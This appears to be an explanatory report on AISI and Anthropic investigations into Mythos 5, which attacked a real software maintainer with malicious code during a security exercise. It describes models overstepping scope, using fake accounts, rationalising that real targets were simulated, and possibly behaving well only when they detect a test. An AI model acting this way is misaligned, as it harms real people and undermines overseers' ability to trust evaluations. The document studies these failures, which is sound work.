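*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the most serious run. AISI started from the summary that the test software produced during context compaction, just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The researchers removed misleading terms, such as "persona" for real people, and then added clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They tested each model with nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, and ran 25 replays at each number. Another AI model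 simulated the outside world, so nothing reached the real internet.

In separate runs, the investigators asked the model about the situation instead of letting it continue the task. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every replay. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 replays. These counts include preparations for an attack as well as attempts.

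These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The incidents were different, but the position of the information may also have mattered. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had received, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work. Mythos 5 followed Anthropic's reminders about scope much less often after a few more turns, so facts in a summary may also influence it less.

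Like Mythos 5, three other Claude models (Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued it. The gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the others.

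### The argument for motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common one, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI agent. But many human programmers use such assistants. Another, which appeared in 17%, was that a properly designed exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This wrongly assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack.

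Mythos 5 used more of these invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. They also all supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, which was that the situation was a simulation. This second point is weaker than it looks because the maintainer was real, so a model that reached the wrong conclusion for any reason would have needed bad arguments to support it. A better test would let a model continue only if it concluded that somebody was real, and check whether its errors then favoured that conclusion.

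Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them complete a task. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect, because AISI lacked information about how the developers trained the models. Anthropic had that information for Mythos 5 but still found no definitive cause.

Both organisations arranged for METR to check their work. Anthropic's agreement, which initially lasts eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. An independent review is particularly useful because Anthropic was investigating its own product and AISI its own test, and both relied heavily on language models to classify what the models had written.

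### Better behaviour with two explanations

To find out whether the behaviour extended beyond one transcript, AISI also created 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models through each of them between two and five times. The table shows how often models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason they gave in their written reasoning when they did not.

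| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery, in per cent | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
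| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it identified practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if an attack were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on transcript length.

The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are also far below the 31% and 33% in Anthropic's simulation. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including creating a fake identity, and used different scenarios.

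Both studies nevertheless found that Claude models newer than Mythos 5 behaved much better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognised that they were probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave well only during the test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The newer Claude models recognised the test much more often, both in their reasoning and when asked.

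XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, and that AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Anthropic's experiment with impossible tasks supports the training explanation, but it measured the effect in simulated scenarios, which a model might also recognise. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers the extreme version of this problem. Running the same 100 exercises more times would not help to choose between the explanations.

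AISI has met the same difficulty in other tests. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

### Models that say their surroundings are simulated

Simulation awareness can also make a test overstate danger, because a model that thinks its targets are fake may do things to them that it would not do to real people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that it also stated, correctly, in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

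Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own simulated exercises. In every run where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, it treated some or all of the situation as fake in its written reasoning. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as fake, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

Such results offer little reassurance that the model would not harm anyone real, because in the incidents Mythos 5 wrote much the same about real systems and people. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

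### Translating internal activity into words

A model's written reasoning may misrepresent why it acts, so investigators with white-box access can compare that reasoning with the model's internal activity. Anthropic used two tools on the incidents. A natural language autoencoder turns internal activity into a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how closely the activity resembles the average activity that comes before a particular word, such as "probably".

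Both tools gave hints of doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. For 44 of the 234 actions where it explicitly called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real. The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in similar text chosen for comparison.

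The autoencoder also seemed to detect rationalisation. Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its environment was simulated and its actions were harmless. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that the autoencoder may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

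Anthropic examined the research model's answers about what it would do if its target were certainly real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said that it would not proceed. In 210 of those 225, it then continued with its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If that comparison covered only the 15 remaining answers, it is weak evidence of a difference, because there would be a 48% chance of finding no sign even if it were just as common in those answers.

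The autoencoder can produce false explanations, and the template lens scores only single words. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to findings supported by both tools, but still calls this evidence weak. It most trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, although both come from the model under investigation.
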